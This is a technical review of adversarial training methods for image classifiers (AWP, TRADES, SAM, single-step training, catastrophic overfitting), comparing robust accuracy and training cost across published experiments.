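Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) works with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES or MART because it keeps their loss functions and changes the weights at which the update is computed. With CIFAR-10 as the only training data, AWP raised the AutoAttack accuracy of these methods by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) shifts the weights in much the same way but trains on clean images, which avoids most of the computation of adversarial training. On its own, SAM gives some protection against very small perturbations but almost none against perturbations of the size used in adversarial training.

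### The AWP update

With the CIFAR-10 settings in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, one training step goes as follows.

1. The software makes adversarial examples for the current weights, w, with ten steps of PGD.
2. It computes the average loss on these examples and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
3. It moves each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, by γ times the length of the layer's weight vector. If that length is 20 and γ is 0.005, the layer moves by 0.1.
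4. At the shifted weights, w + v, it computes the gradient again on the same adversarial examples and takes an ordinary training step.
5. It subtracts v.

In symbols, with g_l for the gradient in layer l and η for the learning rate,

v_l = γ · ‖w_l‖ · g_l / ‖g_l‖

w ← w − η · ∇L(w + v)

When AWP is combined with TRADES, the first item uses the TRADES attack and the later items use the full TRADES loss. The second gradient computation is the only addition to the usual procedure, and it lengthens training by about 8%.

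This solves AWP's optimization problem only approximately, because the adversarial examples are made for the weights w, but the network learns from them at w + v, where other examples might do more harm. In the AWP paper's experiments, alternating two or three times between perturbing the images and perturbing the weights barely improved robust accuracy, and each extra round added ten attack steps. Using five or ten steps to find v instead of one also made almost no difference.

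### Robust overfitting and the last checkpoint

The idea for adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) came from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that had 84% robust accuracy on its training images after 200 epochs, but only 43% on test images. When networks train on clean images, the gap between training and test accuracy is always below 10 points. The ResNet-18's test robustness peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate. Until then, a small random shift in the weights hardly changed the adversarial loss. Afterwards, such shifts changed the loss more as the gap between training and test robustness widened. The same pattern appeared in the AWP experiments with other architectures, datasets and learning-rate schedules.

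Two earlier groups looked for this pattern and missed it. They made adversarial examples for the original weights and reused them after shifting the weights. This underestimates the loss, because an attack made for one network works less well on another. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) notes that measures based on second derivatives generally still keep the adversarial examples fixed.

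Steepness and overfitting could both result from a network fitting its training images too closely. Training with AWP tests more directly whether steepness causes overfitting, because it deliberately reduces steepness. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, averaged over five runs, without and with AWP.

| Dataset | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 → 55.39 | 44.44 → 54.73 |
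| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 → 30.71 | 20.82 → 30.28 |
| SVHN | 53.36 → 59.12 | 44.49 → 55.87 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) improved robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training by 2.6 points at the best checkpoint and 10.3 at the last. Ordinary adversarial training lost more than eight points between the two checkpoints, while AWP lost less than one. About three quarters of AWP's gain at the last checkpoint therefore came from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping would also have done. Anyone who already uses early stopping should expect the 2.6-point gain.

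Alongside that gain, clean accuracy fell from 85.57% to 82.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.33% to 54.19% on CIFAR-100, but rose by 1.7 points on SVHN. When the attack limited the Euclidean length of the change to 128/255, AWP improved both clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets. The AWP researchers suggest that the results differed because photographs are more complicated than digits and because the Euclidean attack is easier to resist.

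An independent test found a smaller benefit. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training and attacked each model with AutoAttack. AWP raised robust accuracy from 37.2% to 45.7% at the end of training, but only from 45.4% to 46.4% with early stopping. The second gain amounts to ten of the 1,000 test images. Three other changes did at least as well with early stopping: averaging the weights over training (47.0%), TRADES (46.6%) and AutoAugment, a stronger form of data augmentation (46.5%).

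### Gains under AutoAttack

The main experiments in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* used larger networks, set γ = 0.005 throughout, and took the best checkpoint for each attack.

| Method | Clean, without → with AWP | AutoAttack, without → with AWP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.07 → 85.57 | 52.60 → 54.04 | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 84.65 → 85.36 | 53.08 → 56.17 | 3.09 |
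| MART | 84.17 → 84.43 | 51.10 → 54.23 | 3.13 |
| Pre-training | 87.89 → 88.33 | 54.92 → 57.39 | 2.47 |
| RST | 89.69 → 88.25 | 59.53 → 60.05 | 0.52 |

With pre-training, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 starts from a network already trained on other data. Robust self-training (RST) uses an ordinary classifier to guess labels for extra images, then trains a network on both these and the original images using the TRADES loss.

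Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains, because AWP also improved the first three methods by 1.3 to 3.9 points under SPSA. This attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so it does not depend on the gradients that masking distorts.

The TRADES gain may be somewhat inflated. Pang and colleagues reached 53.83% with the higher weight decay, and the gain over that baseline is 2.3 points. This is still more than the average gain from replacing ordinary adversarial training with TRADES.

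### Why extra data may leave less to gain

RST uses the TRADES loss, but AWP improved it by only half a point, about a sixth of the gain for TRADES without extra images. AWP also lowered RST's clean accuracy by 1.4 points and its accuracy under FGSM from 69.60% to 67.94%.

AWP works mainly by narrowing the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, which a larger training set also does. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, this gap was 52.1 points at the end of ordinary adversarial training, but 5.7 points when extra unlabelled images were added. Early stopping made no difference with the extra images, because robust accuracy never fell late in training. When there is so little overfitting to prevent, shifting the weights may mainly make the training images harder to fit.

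The result for pre-training fits this explanation. Pre-training also uses outside data, but the network trains for its last 50 epochs on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images and can still overfit to them. AWP added 2.5 points to pre-training, almost as much as it added to TRADES.

Evidence on training with plentiful data is still limited to a single pair of networks. RST used a 28-layer network and TRADES a 34-layer one, both with γ = 0.005. A smaller γ might suit a network that overfits less.

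### Size and direction of the perturbation

AWP gave clear improvements for γ between 0.001 and 0.005, with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. Smaller values hardly flatten the loss, and values that are too large make the network hard to train. The best γ differed slightly between the two losses, but the useful ranges overlapped. The γ used for the smaller network is unclear, because the AWP paper reports the 55.39% result with γ = 0.01 in one place and γ = 0.005 in another.

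The direction of a weight perturbation matters far more than the number of steps used to find it. A random perturbation needs no gradient, so it would remove AWP's extra pass. But random perturbations flattened the loss only when they were at least 0.6 times as long as the weight vector (γ ≥ 0.6). At γ = 1, they produced about the same flatness as AWP at γ = 0.005, which is 200 times smaller. Robust accuracy on test images hardly changed with random perturbations up to γ = 0.3. It fell at γ = 0.6 and above because perturbations that large kept the network from learning its training images.

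Other ways of reducing overfitting did not match AWP in this comparison. The AWP researchers tried two forms of weight penalty and two forms of data augmentation, with settings that Rice and colleagues had tuned. None beat ordinary adversarial training with early stopping.

### Perturbing fewer layers

AWP perturbs the weights in every layer. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) examines whether one layer is enough, using a related method that perturbs a network's activations instead of its weights. A fairly deep layer, such as the output of the third stage of a ResNet, typically worked best. The method can also choose the layer during training by checking at intervals where a perturbation changes the loss most. Perturbing several layers at once was only marginally better than perturbing the best single layer and took longer.

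That work concerns generalization more broadly, so it does not show whether AWP could skip most layers without losing robustness. Even if it could, this would save at most a twelfth of the computation, because AWP uses only one of its twelve passes per batch to find v.

### SAM as a substitute

SAM omits the ten attack passes and takes two passes per batch. It computes the gradient on a batch of clean images, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient again there, and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. In the original version, ρ is a fixed length for the whole network, whereas AWP's limit for each layer is relative to the size of that layer's weights.

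Training a network to tolerate changes in its weights might also help it tolerate attacks on its input, because the two can have the same effect on a layer's output. In a single layer that turns x into Wx, changing the input by δ changes the output by Wδ, and changing the weights by V changes it by Vx. For any attack δ on a non-zero input x, some V gives Vx = Wδ. But that V depends on the image, while SAM looks for one V that most increases the loss over the whole batch. A network can therefore withstand that shared change and still be vulnerable to changes chosen for each image.

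Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained for 100 epochs, averaged three runs and attacked with ten-step PGD. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
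| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

Against attacks of size 1/255, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised robust accuracy by 16.5 points, to 56.1%, without lowering clean accuracy. When the attack size doubled to 2/255, robust accuracy fell to 15.6%. The network trained against attacks of size 8/255 lost only three points from the same increase.

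The main results don't include a test at 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10. SAM's robust accuracy at 8/255 cannot exceed the 15.6% it reaches at 2/255, because an attacker with the larger budget can make every change that the smaller one allows. It is probably close to zero, given how fast it falls between 1/255 and 2/255. Models trained with ordinary adversarial training classify about half of the images correctly at 8/255.

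Wei, Zhu and Zhang suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for users who cannot accept any loss of clean accuracy or much more computation. For users who can accept a small loss, adversarial training at 1/255 is a better option in the same table. Its clean accuracy was one point lower than that of SAM at ρ = 0.4, but its robust accuracy at 2/255 was 60 points higher. It used ten-step PGD, so it needed far more computation. The comparison omits single-step adversarial training, which would have been the natural competitor because it needs two passes, like SAM.

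### The 2024 tests of SAM

A later, larger study, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, ICML 2024), added AutoAttack, more datasets and other architectures. Its AutoAttack tests on CIFAR limited the Euclidean length of the change to 32/255, a quarter of the usual limit. Adversarial training used attacks of 8/255 per pixel value, which can be about 14 times as long as the test limit. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

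| Dataset | Ordinary training | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 / 31.7 | 94.7 / 51.8 | 84.5 / 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.5 / 11.4 | 78.7 / 25.4 | 58.3 / 52.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.4 / 2.5 | 57.9 / 10.3 | 32.3 / 27.7 |

SAM also improved robustness under AutoAttack, so its effect at small budgets is not just a result of PGD failing to find adversarial examples. The case for SAM looks strongest on Tiny ImageNet, where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 25 points. However, small attacks still succeeded on about nine in ten of those images after SAM training.

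The opening comparison in the 2024 paper overstates SAM's gain. It compares SAM's 25.4% on CIFAR-100 with 3.4% for a network trained with Adam, a popular optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which is standard for these networks, reached 11.4%, so SAM's advantage shrinks from 22 percentage points to 14. The paper also reports two different results for SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another.

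SAM's benefit varied with architecture. It raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.9 points for the ResNet-18, but by 2.4 for a wide residual network and 2.9 for a small vision transformer. The ResNet-18 result matches the run with ρ = 0.1, so a larger ρ might have helped the others more. ESAM, a version of SAM designed to use less computation, reached 51.6% on the ResNet-18 at ρ = 0.4, almost the same as SAM's 51.8%.

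SAM came closer to adversarial training in a small test of word-replacement attacks on film reviews. It reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1%, and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. The adversarial training was a weak version that added examples from one of the attacks to the training data. It brought the success rates for the same attack to 16.9% and 71.7%, but gave little or no protection against the other attack, whereas SAM helped against both.

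Zhang, He and colleagues also tested AWP at their small Euclidean budget. It raised the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's AutoAttack accuracy from 79.5% to 80.1% and lowered its clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0%. Even at this budget, AutoAttack accuracy was 28 points higher with AWP than with SAM at ρ = 0.4.

Both SAM studies explain the difference in strength with a simplified model. In this model, one input feature usually matches the label, and no small attack can flip it. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label, with average size η, and an attacker can reverse them. A linear classifier becomes more robust by relying more on the first feature. Adversarial training with budget ε multiplies the first feature's weight, relative to the others, by η/(η − ε), while SAM with a weight change of size r multiplies it by about 1 + (2/3)r². If η is 0.1 and both ε and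 r are 0.05, adversarial training doubles this relative weight and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%.

The true effect in this model is even smaller. The proof in the 2023 paper omits a factor of 1/(2d) from an exponent, where d is the number of weak features. With the factor restored, SAM's relative increase is r²/(3d). The theory therefore predicts that SAM improves on ordinary training, but by far less than adversarial training does.

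### Whether flatness explains the gains

AWP and SAM both aim for a flat loss, one that changes little when the weights change. Stutz and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence that flatness correlates with robustness. They measured how much each network's adversarial loss rose when they shifted the weights, generating new adversarial examples for each shift. The correlation between the rise under random shifts and adversarial loss on test images was 0.85 across their networks. For worst-case shifts, the kind that AWP trains against, it was only 0.54, though they caution that this measure depends more on the size of the shift. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) also uses flat minima to explain the benefits of data augmentation.

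Much of this correlation seems to reflect robust overfitting. Stutz and colleagues grouped their methods by robust accuracy at the end of training. The best group averaged 45.7% and the worst 39.0%, but with early stopping the same groups averaged 46.4% and 45.6%. Early stopping also makes the loss flatter, so flatness may still be part of the explanation, though little difference between the groups remains for it to explain.

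Flatter loss also did not always mean higher robust accuracy. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that looks for wide minima, had the flattest loss under random weight shifts in the main comparison, but its robust accuracy at the end of training was 41.4%, compared with 45.7% for AWP. The network trained with Entropy-SGD fitted its training images less well, as did the networks trained with large random weight shifts.

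The result can depend on how researchers measure flatness. Many use the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled the weights of one network without affecting its robustness, the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian ranged from 505 to 7,936. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that another common measure, the sum of the eigenvalues, can be small even when the loss curves strongly, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel.

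For SAM there is a further difficulty, since it flattens the loss on clean images. Stutz and colleagues argue that flatness of the clean loss cannot be expected to track robustness. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, found a reason why it can mislead. They derived a formula for sharpness in a classifier's last layer:

sharpness = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j)

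Here w is the layer's weights, φ is its input, and ŷ_j is the predicted probability of class j. The sum is 0.5 when the network assigns 50% to each of two classes and about 0.02 when it assigns 99% to one of them. High confidence therefore makes the loss flat, whether or not the prediction is correct.

Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness over ten steps of a PGD attack at 8/255. It peaked at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss stayed high. The attack had moved the image into a flat region where the network misclassified it with high confidence. They also multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. With larger factors, the loss stayed flat for longer during a weak attack before suddenly jumping. This rescaling doesn't change the predicted classes, so all these networks have the same robust accuracy.

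These experiments measured flatness at individual inputs in networks trained on clean images. They are evidence against the idea that a flat loss on clean images improves robustness, which is the hope behind using SAM. They are weaker evidence against AWP, because AWP flattens the loss on adversarial examples.

Walter and colleagues claimed a limited guarantee that low sharpness at a trained network's minimum keeps the loss from rising much near each training image. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, disproved it with three training examples that share an input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. The average gradient is then zero, but the gradient for each example is not, and the proof left out these individual gradients. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a correctly classified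 example by more than 210 times what the guarantee allows. The omission also matters in real networks. When Opazo shifted the last layer's input in five CIFAR-10 ResNets by up to 0.3% of its length in the worst direction, the loss rose by more than the sharpness term for every test image.

Opazo also showed that the sharpness formula depends on which weights are used to represent a classifier. Adding the same vector to every class's weights raises all the scores equally and changes no prediction, but it can make the measured sharpness arbitrarily large. AWP's limit on perturbation size has the same flaw in the last layer, because it grows with the norm of the weights. The effect on AWP is probably minor, since the loss gradient never changes this shared part of the weights and weight decay shrinks it.

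## Measured training cost

Users of these methods need to know the training time and memory use, which a count of forward-backward passes does not measure directly. The number of passes predicts training time fairly well when everything else stays the same, but published comparisons often change the training schedule or the network as well. The choice of baseline can then affect the reported speedup more than the method does. In timings by Wong and colleagues, single-step adversarial training is 780 times as fast as one version of PGD training but less than three times as fast as another.

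### From passes to hours

AWP's extra pass adds 9% to the computation of ten-step PGD training, close to the 8% that the AWP paper reports. It would add 50% to single-step training, which needs only two passes per batch.

Luo and colleagues measured a larger difference when they timed several methods on the same kind of GPU. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 0.024 GPU hours with TRADES and 0.034 with AWP, or 42% more. With a 28-layer wide residual network, the times were 0.161 and 0.192 hours, or 19% more. They do not say which loss they used with AWP. The TRADES loss uses both the clean and the attacked copy of each image, so if they used it, AWP's extra gradient would add two passes to about twelve. That is a 17% increase, close to the measured 19%. The 42% is harder to explain, though fixed work such as copying the weights may take a larger share of the time in a small network.

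TRADES takes slightly more computation than PGD training. *SORA* lists 12 forward and 11 backward passes for ten-step TRADES, compared with 11 of each for PGD training. It also lists TRADES as using about three times as much memory.

SAM takes two passes and gives far less robustness than single-step adversarial training. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is at most 15.6%, while the better single-step methods reach 44% to 50% under AutoAttack.

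Activation thresholding scans at most 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which takes negligible compute next to the adversarial training that comes before it. The total should also include the search for the best threshold fraction, c^r, which can take far more compute than the scan. Testing a single value of c^r with AutoAttack takes 30 million forward evaluations for Square Attack alone if 6,000 of the 10,000 test images withstand all 5,000 of its attempts. Searching on 1,000 validation images would need a tenth as many.

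The network affects how closely training time follows the number of passes. In the faster of the two setups that Wong and colleagues timed, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD (eight passes), 25.4 seconds with single-step training (two passes) and 13.1 seconds with "free" training (one pass), or about 13 seconds per pass in all three cases.

The pass count was a poorer guide for a small MNIST network in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. With K attack steps, an epoch took about

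5.4 + 2.65·K seconds

An ordinary epoch took 5.4 seconds, and each attack step added only about half that time. Ten-step training therefore took six times as long as ordinary training.

### Two baselines for the same method

The original PGD training code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on Wong and colleagues' hardware. Wong and colleagues then adopted two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. A cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily and then falls, reduced the number of epochs, and half-precision arithmetic made each epoch faster. The table lists how long each method took to reach about 45% robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

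| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Seven-step PGD, faster setup | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| "Free" training, faster setup | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| Single-step training, faster setup | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

The faster setup, which also used a different network, made PGD training 284 times as fast while keeping all seven attack steps. Replacing the seven steps with one sped up training by a further factor of 2.8. A single-step epoch took a quarter as long as a PGD epoch, but single-step training needed 15 epochs to reach 45%, while PGD needed 10.

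The ratio of training times would be different for a higher robust accuracy target. In the faster setup, PGD reached 50.7% after 69 minutes of training. The best single-step network in the same comparison reached 46.1% after 12 minutes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The main risk of single-step training is what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robust accuracy that often happens within one epoch. Accuracy under FGSM, the one-step attack, usually rises at the same time, so the model appears to be improving to anyone who monitors training with FGSM.

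A single step of fixed size always tests the network at about the same distance from the image. The network can reduce its training loss by classifying correctly at that distance while making mistakes closer to the image. PGD takes smaller steps and finds those mistakes. *SORA* demonstrates this on a CIFAR-10 network that was trained with FGSM at 8/255 and then attacked with several budgets.

| Budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
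|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17 | 0.19 |
| 5/255 | 91.33 | 0.04 |
| 9/255 | 58.07 | 0.04 |
| 13/255 | 49.33 | 0.07 |

A one-step change of 3/255 caused more errors in this network than a change three times as large. In a network without this defect, larger changes cause more errors.

Small differences in settings can trigger the collapse. With a random start, Wong and colleagues reached 46.1% robust accuracy using a step of 10/255, but 0.00% using a step of 16/255. They partly fixed the failed run by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping training when it fell. This gave 40.4% robust accuracy but only 70.9% clean accuracy, compared with 86.1% clean accuracy without the early stop.

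Robust accuracy also depends on the network. *SORA* repeated single-step training with a random start and measured 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on the architecture that Wong and colleagues had used, but 0.00% on a 28-layer wide residual network. On a standard ResNet-18, accuracy averaged 14.15%, with a standard deviation of 20.01. Three runs would give these figures if two collapsed to zero and the third reached about 42%.

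Most newer single-step methods are designed to prevent the collapse. N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise and does not clip the result to the budget. GradAlign penalises the network when the gradients at neighbouring points point in different directions. NuAT penalises predictions that change too much around an image, and LIET removes label information during training.

### The FastAT Benchmark

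In April 2026 Pan and Yao published a comparison of more than twenty such methods under the same conditions. They reimplemented each one and used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with the same learning-rate schedule, no extra data and three random seeds. For each run they kept the version of the network with the highest PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations for AutoAttack.

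| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| Single step, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |

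Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, which moves slightly towards the current weights after every update:

average ← 0.9995 · average + 0.0005 · current weights

The averaged network is the one that people test and use. With these settings, it reflects roughly the last five epochs of training. Averaging needs no gradients and lengthened PGD training by 1%, and AutoAttack accuracy was 6.2 points higher with it.

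Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, along with label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full certainty. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's two PGD rows, one with averaging and one without.

Plain PGD used at most 1.30 GB of memory, while PGD with weight averaging and four simple single-step methods, including N-FGSM, used 1.39 GB. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Averaging stores a second copy of the weights, so the single-step methods probably used it and plain PGD probably did not. Plain PGD may have lacked something else too, since Stutz and colleagues gained only 1.6 points by adding weight averaging to early-stopped adversarial training.

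The fair baseline for LIET is therefore PGD with averaging. LIET looks 5.7 points more robust than plain PGD, but it is half a point less robust than PGD with averaging and trains in 37% of the time. This is still a good result for single-step training, although LIET is Pan and Yao's own earlier method, so an independent test would be useful.

The results were similar on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, LIET reached 26.64% in a third of the time that PGD with averaging took to reach 26.90%. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET took 40% of the time and reached 19.88%, compared with 19.77% for PGD with averaging, a difference within the variation between runs.

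The choice of attack also affects the ranking. On CIFAR-10, LIET was 1.8 points ahead of PGD training with averaging under a 50-step PGD attack, but behind it under AutoAttack. If only the PGD attack had been used, LIET, which took less compute to train, would have appeared more robust as well.

The benchmark may understate the risk of catastrophic overfitting because it keeps the best checkpoint from each run. Plain FGSM training without a random start scored 37.28% under AutoAttack in the benchmark, but it ended at 0.00% in the *SORA* experiments. Someone who trains without regular PGD checks would get the second result, and those checks also take time.

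Some methods for preventing the collapse lose most of the time that single-step training saves. GradAlign took 81% as long as plain PGD on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,573 for PGD with averaging, and reached only 17.87%. Other methods need more memory. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information accumulated in earlier ones, used 18.57 GB on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET.

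### Adapting the step size

SORA (ICML 2026) is designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting without extra passes. It shortens the attack step when the loss near the images starts to curve.

Single-step training already computes a gradient g with respect to the pixels at the random starting point. When the software later computes the weight gradient on the finished adversarial example, it can carry the calculation back to the pixels almost for free, which gives a second gradient, g′. If the loss is close to linear, the two are nearly equal. SORA compares them and sets the maximum step for the next batch:

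v = running average of sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁

α\* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) )

‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, so the ratio is 1 when g′ equals g. The default settings are α₀ = 0.02 and, for ε = 8/255, α_max = 16/255 (about 0.063). If v is 0.9, the formula gives 0.2, so the maximum step is capped at α_max. If v is 0.5, the maximum step is 0.04, or about 10/255. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α\*, so the network cannot adapt to a single distance.

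On CIFAR-10, SORA reached 43.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as N-FGSM at 43.95%, and both used two passes per batch. Ten-step PGD training reached 46.15% but used eleven passes per batch. SORA did much better than N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, reaching 35.54% compared with 1.90%. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet with a wide residual network, reaching 14.31% compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM.

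### Avoiding pixel gradients

The low-rank Householder expansion (LRHE) uses forward evaluations to find directions in which a ReLU network is sensitive, so it removes the attack's gradient steps and never needs a gradient with respect to the pixels. It relies on the network behaving like a linear function close to a given image, where small changes leave the same units switched on. For each layer, LRHE subtracts the values before the ReLU from the values after it, then passes the difference through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. This gives a direction in the space of class scores. Training penalises the network if moving the scores in that direction changes its answer.

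An LRHE epoch on MNIST took 12.7 seconds, equivalent to an epoch of PGD training with 2.8 steps. An epoch of 40-step PGD training took 110.5 seconds, 8.7 times as long. For three-step PGD, the timing formula gives 13.4 seconds, only slightly longer than LRHE. The next table compares accuracy under AutoAttack, with the perturbation budget given as a fraction of the image's Euclidean length.

| Budget | Ordinary training | LRHE | Three-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
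|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17 | 99.27 | 99.19 | 99.20 |
| 0.075 | 88.40 | 94.94 | 96.15 | 96.64 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

LRHE matches PGD training only at attack budgets so small that they hardly affect even a network with ordinary training. At larger budgets, three-step PGD gives more robustness for almost the same training time. The LRHE network was also the best of 25 runs from different random starts. Together, those runs take 318 seconds per epoch, nearly three times as long as one run of 40-step PGD.

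### Attacking fewer images

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, kept the ten attack steps but attacked only a quarter of the images in each batch. Their better method favours images for which the network's score for the correct class is close to its highest score for any other class. These images lie near the decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the network's prediction. The network also trains on clean copies of the whole batch.

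The method should take about four passes instead of eleven, but training on CIFAR-10 took 198.5 minutes, only 22% less than the 255.6 minutes for full PGD training. Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction, although the full run took only 1.29 times as long. A GPU may process a quarter of a batch only slightly faster than a whole one, which would explain why the measured saving was much smaller than the pass count suggests.

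Training on the boundary images instead of a random quarter raised robust accuracy under 40-step PGD from 30.23% to 40.25%. Full PGD training reached 38.02%, but that is a weak baseline. A ResNet-18 in the *SORA* experiments reached 50.99% under ten-step PGD after ordinary ten-step adversarial training. The ten-step attack is somewhat weaker, but not by enough to explain the gap. Ye and colleagues planned to test with AutoAttack, but their results tables contain only PGD.

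### Costs outside the timed run

Most timings cover one successful run and leave out the search for its settings. With N-FGSM, halving the step size raised accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack from 18.84% to 37.08% on PathMNIST, but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10, so a user with a new dataset would have to try several values. Six single-step runs need twelve passes per batch in total, which is more than a single run of ten-step PGD training needs.

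SORA uses the same settings for every dataset, which should avoid this. But when its developers tested 27 combinations of its three settings on PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%. Although the default reached 45.56%, accuracy varied so much with the settings that the default is not guaranteed to do as well on an untested dataset.

Times from different papers are also hard to compare because the hardware differs. Wong and colleagues used an RTX 2080 Ti for CIFAR-10, the LRHE experiments used an RTX 3090, and the *SORA* experiments used an RTX 4090. Number format also affects training time. On ImageNet, half-precision arithmetic cut single-step training from 14.6 hours to 12.1, but this speed-up depends on GPUs with special circuits for it.

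Training times also leave out the computation needed to run the finished network. AWP, TRADES and SAM don't change the network's architecture, so they add no computation at this stage. Clipping and thresholding add a simple operation for each activation they modify. A larger network needs much more computation. When Mądry and colleagues made their layers ten times wider, a typical layer needed about 100 times as many multiplications per image.

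The FastAT Benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs, but the most useful comparison would allow each method the same amount of time or measure how long each takes to reach the same robust accuracy. In the time LIET takes to complete 100 epochs, PGD with weight averaging could complete about 37. The 69-minute PGD run by Wong and colleagues lasted about 39 epochs, so PGD might keep most of its robustness in a shorter run, reducing LIET's advantage.

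## Tests with stronger and adaptive attacks

Comparisons of training time rely on each method's measured robust accuracy, which a stronger attack may lower. Retests have cut the robust accuracy of many low-compute defences to nearly zero, often from 50% or more for methods that round, prune or zero a network's values. TRADES has a milder problem, in that some of its training runs look much more robust than they are. Activation thresholding improved accuracy under AutoAttack, but the original results tables show signs of gradient masking at high thresholds.

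### How a defence hides adversarial examples

An attack computes the gradient with respect to the pixels by working backwards through the network and multiplying the slopes of its functions. Where a function is flat, its slope is zero, so everything that passes through it drops out of the gradient. Rounding is flat except at its jumps, a cap is flat above its limit, and thresholding is flat between −c and c.

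Suppose a layer has a threshold of 0.010 and one of its units has an activation of 0.009. The unit's output and slope are both zero, so the gradient through it is zero. But if the attacker raised the activation by 0.002, the output would jump from 0 to 0.011. If the unit feeds a wrong class with a weight of 50, that class's score would rise by 0.55. An adversarial example may well exist that an attack following the gradient would miss.

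Athalye and colleagues call gradients of this kind shattered. They describe two other ways a defence can spoil the gradient: randomness, which changes it on every run, and very long chains of computation, which make it vanish or explode. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, seven relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

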